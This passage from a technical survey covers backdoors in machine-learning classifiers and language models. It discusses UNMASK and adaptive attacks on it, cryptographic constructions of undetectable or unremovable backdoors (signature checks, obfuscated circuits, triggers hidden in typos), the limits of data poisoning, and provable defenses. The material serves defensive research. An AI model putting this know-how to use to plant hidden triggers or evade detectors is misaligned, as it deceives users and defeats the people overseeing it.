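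An attacker could try to defeat this method at its first stage by making the poisoned examples too varied to form a cluster. The later training would then use the wrong trigger or only some of the real ones. Chapagain and colleagues didn't measure how often their detector finds the right examples, so it is hard to tell how easily an attacker could do this. They also changed the labels of the poisoned examples in all three attacks, so they didn't test clean-label poisoning.

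UNMASK can remove backdoors as well as detect them, but only after it has found the trigger. It trains the backdoored model to make the same predictions on prompts with the trigger as a frozen copy makes on those prompts without it. With 512 unlabeled prompts, this reduced the average attack success rate from 95% to 1%. The repair can't start until a triggered input reaches the model and the detector flags it, whereas BEEAR and targeted LAT can start before anyone has used the trigger.

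Wang and colleagues tried several other ways around UNMASK besides the penalty. When they used common words such as "please" as triggers, which fit naturally into a prompt, UNMASK still caught every triggered input. Triggers made of several words were sometimes more effective, because UNMASK hides only one token at a time and leaves the rest of the trigger visible. The detection rate fell to 61% for one three-word trigger with one target. These adaptive tests measured only detection, so they don't show how well the repair would work if UNMASK identified just one word of a longer trigger.

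## What cryptographic constructions prove

Adaptive tests cover only the attacks that someone has thought of and tried. Cryptography offers a different kind of evidence, namely a proof that no efficient method can defeat a backdoor as long as some standard problem is hard to solve. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as the length of a secret key. The value of such a proof to an attacker depends on which property it establishes:

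- *Undetectable:* no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from a clean one. In the black-box version the tester sees only outputs, and in the white-box version the tester has all the weights.
- *Unelicitable:* no efficient search can find an input that triggers the backdoor.
- *Unremovable:* no efficient repair can disable the backdoor and keep the model useful.

BEEAR and targeted LAT try to remove backdoors, so a backdoor can be undetectable or unelicitable and still be vulnerable to them. For example, a program might misbehave when it receives a password whose hash (a value computed from the password that doesn't reveal it) matches a stored value. Nobody can realistically trigger this without the password, but anyone who reads the code can see the comparison and delete it.

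### A signature check inside a classifier

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, defined these backdoors formally and built two kinds. The first works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. The attacker keeps a secret key that can sign any message, and the model contains a public key that can check a signature but not create one. The backdoored classifier $\tilde h$ reads its input as a message $w$, a bit $y$ for the answer the attacker wants, and a possible signature $\sigma$:

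$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y),\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To activate the backdoor, the attacker changes only $y$ and the bits of the signature. In a loan application, these could be the last digits of the requested amount.

The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Under that assumption, no efficient procedure that lacks the secret key can find an input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ, even if it has access to all the weights. The backdoor is therefore unelicitable, but it is undetectable only in the black-box sense. Someone who recognizes the signature check in the weights could remove it.

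Ordinary training may leave the signature check in place. The check always outputs "no" on inputs without a valid signature, so if it ends in a ReLU or a threshold gate, the gradients of its weights are zero. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also prove that three copies of any network, joined by a majority vote, behave like the original but have a zero gradient at every weight. Changing one weight can alter only one vote, which can't change the majority, so gradient descent never changes the weights. A defender could still remove the backdoor by editing the weights in other ways, and a model that fine-tuning can't change at all would look suspicious.

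### Bypassing the check from inside

A latent perturbation can skip the signature check, as it can any trigger condition with a simple effect. The verification can consist of many small checks followed by a single AND, which produces one bit $s$. That bit controls a switch between the normal answer $N$ and the attacker's answer $b$. If all three are 0 or 1, one way to build the switch is

$$\text{output}=\mathrm{ReLU}(N-s)+\mathrm{ReLU}(b+s-1).$$

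This equals $N$ when $s=0$ and $b$ when $s=1$. The cryptography only makes it hard to find an input that sets $s$ to 1 without the signing key, so a perturbation that raises $s$ to 1 after the check has the same effect as a valid signature.

A gradient search could still miss it. With $N=1$ and $b=0$, the output is $1-s$, so a search can tell from the gradient that raising $s$ changes the answer. With $N=0$ and $b=1$, the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$, and most software sets its slope to zero at $s=0$, where the search begins. If the switch uses threshold gates, as in the paper's simplest version, the gradient is zero in both cases. These details matter more for a latent defense than the strength of the signature scheme.

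The perturbation also has to come late enough in the network, because one applied before the signature check is complete would have to supply intermediate values that the rest of the check accepts, which could be as hard as forging a signature. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that some signature checks fit into four layers, so an attacker could probably place one near the end of a deep classifier, above every layer that the defense perturbs.

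An attacker could also make the harmful behavior depend on information in the trigger. Suppose the weights contain encrypted instructions and the trigger contains the 128-bit key. Raising $s$ alone would produce nonsense, because the perturbation would also have to supply the right key out of $2^{128}$ possibilities. Such a perturbation exists by the cut argument, but the gradient doesn't show whether a search is close to it. However, encryption protects only behavior that the model can't produce some other way. If the decrypted instructions amount to "answer harmful requests", a perturbation in a later layer could turn off refusal without the key.

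The signature backdoor is mostly the easier case for a latent defense. The trigger contains the attacker's chosen answer, but that answer is only one bit, and a perturbation can also set it.

### A trigger that flips every feature

The second construction by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues has no switch. It is a classifier with one hidden layer of $m$ random features,

$$\phi_i(x)=\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big),$$

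and its answer is the sign of $w\cdot\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ lists all the features and training chooses $w$. An honest developer draws each vector $g_i$ from a normal distribution. The attacker draws them so that $g_i\cdot k$ is always very close to a whole number plus one half, for a secret vector $k$. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle, apart from whole cycles, so

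$$\phi_i(x+k)\approx-\phi_i(x),$$

and the classifier's answer flips.

If certain lattice problems are hard, this backdoor is undetectable even to someone with all the weights and training data. The attacker can run the prescribed training on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers that training uses. But the trigger is easy to copy, since anyone who sees an input with and without it can subtract one from the other to get $k$.

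For latent defenses, the important fact is that the drift is about $-2\Phi(x)$, so it is different for every input. It also defeats any repair limited to the last layer. Whatever new weights $w'$ the defender trains,

$$w'\cdot\Phi(x+k)\approx-\,w'\cdot\Phi(x),$$

so the trigger still flips the answer. Only a change to the features themselves could remove the backdoor, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open how well it would survive gradient training of the whole network.

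A latent search would probably not lead the defense to this trigger either. If $w$ has length 1, moving $\Phi(x)$ a distance of $|w\cdot\Phi(x)|$ reaches the decision boundary. That distance is at most half the length of the drift. The same move works on a clean classifier, so there is no particular reason to expect training against it to affect the backdoor.

This proof does not cover language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that it applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, while pre-trained models have many layers and their weights follow no known distribution.

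*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a stronger form of undetectability, in which no test can distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, even with unlimited computing power. With that much power, one could check whether a model has any working trigger. If this check can't distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, nearly all clean models must have working triggers too, and the attacker's advantage is knowing one. To remove the backdoor, a defense would have to make the model more robust than a clean one.

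### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to deep networks by redefining a clean model as one that an honest developer has obfuscated before release, for instance to protect trade secrets. The developer converts the trained network to a Boolean circuit, applies indistinguishability obfuscation, and converts the result back to a network. The obfuscation rewrites a circuit without changing its behavior. If two circuits have the same size and give the same output for every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

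The attacker adds a backdoor just before the obfuscation step. If $C$ is the honest circuit and $\hat C$ the malicious one, the combined circuit is

$$\tilde C(x)=T(x)\,\hat C(x)+\big(1-T(x)\big)\,C(x).$$

The switch $T(x)$ is 1 only if the input contains a valid signature and a secret seed. To check the seed, the circuit expands it with a pseudorandom generator and compares the result with a stored string.

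The proof replaces the stored string with a truly random one. No efficient test can detect the change, because none can distinguish the generator's output from a random string. The generator turns seeds of $\lambda$ bits into strings of $2\lambda$ bits, so the chance that some seed matches a truly random string is at most $2^\lambda/2^{2\lambda}=2^{-\lambda}$. Without a match, $T$ is always 0 and the circuit computes the same function as $C$, so the obfuscated versions of the two circuits are indistinguishable.

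In the language-model version, $\hat C$ is an entire malicious model, and the attacker hides the seed in the prompt. For example, the attacker can encode the seed in typos, with a correct spelling for 0 and a misspelling for 1. The theorem assumes that a suitable way of hiding messages in text exists. This version leaves out the signature, so someone who learns the seed can reuse it.

Before obfuscation, this is the easy case for a latent defense, because $T$ is a single yes-or-no signal and $\hat C$ needs no further information from the trigger. After obfuscation, the theorem rules out any efficient test for the backdoor. If BEEAR's search could reliably produce the malicious behavior in backdoored networks but not in clean ones, running it would be such a test. The search therefore cannot do this, even though a perturbation that imitates the trigger still exists.

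The theorem doesn't prove that the backdoor would survive BEEAR's training, which might disable it without the defender noticing. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that their backdoors are undetectable, but they don't prove that the backdoors can't be removed. Neither their proofs nor those of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues deal with perturbed hidden states.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes this form of obfuscation as still impractical, and someone expecting ordinary transformer weights would notice an obfuscated circuit. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that simple changes to the input defeat their specific constructions. Adding noise destroys a seed hidden in the least significant digits, and a second language model could correct the typos. But they expect modified attacks could get around such fixes.

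Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analyze a related defense that averages the classifier's outputs over noisy copies of the input. The defense works if the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor. However, an attacker who knows the noise level can design a trigger that survives the noise, and too much noise makes the classifier useless.

### A backdoor that no efficient repair can fix

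The closest result to a proof that a backdoor can't be removed comes from *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), which uses a game to define when defense is possible. The attacker picks a function $f$, receives a randomly chosen trigger $x^*$, and produces a function $f^*$ that gives the wrong answer at $x^*$ but differs from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender then receives either $f$ with an ordinary random input or $f^*$ with its trigger, and has to tell which. This task is easier than finding the trigger, because the defender is given the suspicious input and only has to detect the backdoor while the model is running.

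If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there are circuits for which no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. In the proof, $f$ is an obfuscated circuit whose outputs look random, and $f^*$ is a similar circuit with a single output flipped.

This also limits repair. Suppose a repair method changes an ordinary output with probability $a$ and corrects the output at the trigger with probability $c$. A defender could repair the function, compare its answer on the suspicious input before and after, and report a backdoor if the answer changed. This strategy would win with probability

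$$\tfrac12(1-a)+\tfrac12c=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(c-a).$$

No efficient strategy can succeed with probability noticeably above one half, so $c$ can't be noticeably larger than $a$. A repair that preserves 99% of ordinary outputs can therefore correct the trigger at most about 1% of the time. This limit applies to every efficient method, including any based on latent perturbation.

However, the function in this proof has no pattern to relearn. In a language model, the correct behavior at the trigger usually resembles the correct behavior on similar prompts, and safety training relies on this resemblance. The theorem rules out an efficient defense that works for all circuits, but not one that works for the models people train.

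### What poisoned data can't install

The attackers in these constructions have more control than most attackers in the experiments, who planted their backdoors through training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that attackers limited to poisoning can't install a trigger rule that is too hard to learn. If training on $m$ labeled examples produces a model that applies the rule correctly to new inputs, then the rule can be learned from $m$ examples. A defender with $m$ labeled examples of their own can then run the same training and obtain a working copy of the rule.

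Experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters fit this result. When the secret key was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction began to succeed together. Both stayed at chance when Kaneko drew the key so that recovering the rule was a standard hard problem in cryptography.

The theorem covers dirty-label poisoning, in which the secret rule affects training only through the labels, but not poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimized using the secret. It also assumes that the defender has labeled examples with and without the trigger, which a defender using BEEAR or targeted LAT doesn't have. Because the theorem concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, it doesn't show that anyone can detect, trigger or remove the backdoor without those examples.

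The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly. Kaneko cites the work of Draguns and colleagues (2024) on unelicitable backdoors in transformers as an example. An attacker who can do this can choose where the check ends and whether the harmful behavior needs a key from the trigger. So a proof that nobody can find the trigger doesn't settle whether a latent perturbation can elicit the behavior.

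### When defense is provably possible

The game also has positive results. Without a limit on computing time, the best probability with which the defender can guarantee a win is

$$\max\big(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\big),$$

where $\Theta$ hides constant factors and $d$ is the VC dimension of the class of functions. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Defense works when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$, so a backdoor that affects fewer inputs is easier to defend against.

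The defender labels about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs with the suspect function, learns a fresh function from them, and compares the two on the suspicious input. The random inputs will probably miss the backdoor, so the fresh function should give the original answer. Repeating this and taking a majority vote makes the result more reliable. For this defense to work on a class with a VC dimension of seven billion, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one in seven billion inputs, and each round of learning would need well over a billion samples.

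Christiano and colleagues also prove that an efficient defense exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. The converse fails in at least one formal setting, so defense can be easier than learning. Small decision trees, for example, have a very fast defense when inputs are uniformly random. A leaf at depth $j$ receives a fraction $2^{-j}$ of these inputs, so a backdoor that affects very few inputs has to involve a deep leaf. The defender rejects any input that ends up too deep in the tree.

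This defense examines how the function computes its answer, which Christiano and colleagues call a "mechanistic" defense. They also describe a logical formula that makes such defenses look harder. It differs from a much simpler formula on a single input. On random inputs, every gate receives each possible combination of values at least one time in eight, so no individual gate receives an unusual combination when the trigger arrives.

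They consider mechanistic defenses more promising than learning-based ones for deceptive alignment, where learning itself produces the problem. Deceptive alignment also has no counterpart to the requirement that the attack must work for a randomly chosen trigger.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that some backdoors are removable even though they are undetectable. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without first finding them. Suppose a program $P$ adds numbers correctly except on 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, choose a random number $u$ and compute

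$$P\big(P(x+u)+P(y-u)\big).$$

The $u$ cancels out, and the first two calculations use random inputs on which the program is usually right. Repeating this with new values of $u$ and taking the majority answer makes errors very rare, without locating any of the bad inputs.

The idea extends to models whose correct answers have a known mathematical structure. If the correct answers are close to a linear function, the defender picks two random points on a line through the suspicious input and extrapolates from the model's answers there. Repeating this and taking the median gives an answer that the attacker can influence only slightly, though the allowed error grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions. A similar method works for polynomials, but the allowed error grows much faster.

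Another of their methods produces a complete clean model. It applies when the inputs are uniformly random strings of $+1$ and $-1$ and the correct answer is close to a combination of parity functions whose nonzero weights are all large. The method queries the suspect model to identify those parities, then estimates their weights from trusted data. With high probability the attacker has no influence on the list of parities, so the new model has essentially the same distribution whether or not the original had a backdoor.

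The suspect model only has to be accurate on average, which the defender can test. The strong assumptions are about the task. The defender must know the structure of the correct answers, and the proofs require uniformly distributed inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show that some such assumption is necessary. For arbitrary input distributions, a repair that uses only the model's outputs can't in general be much more efficient than training a new model from trusted data. The correct answers to arbitrary prompts have no known comparable structure, so these methods don't apply directly to language models.
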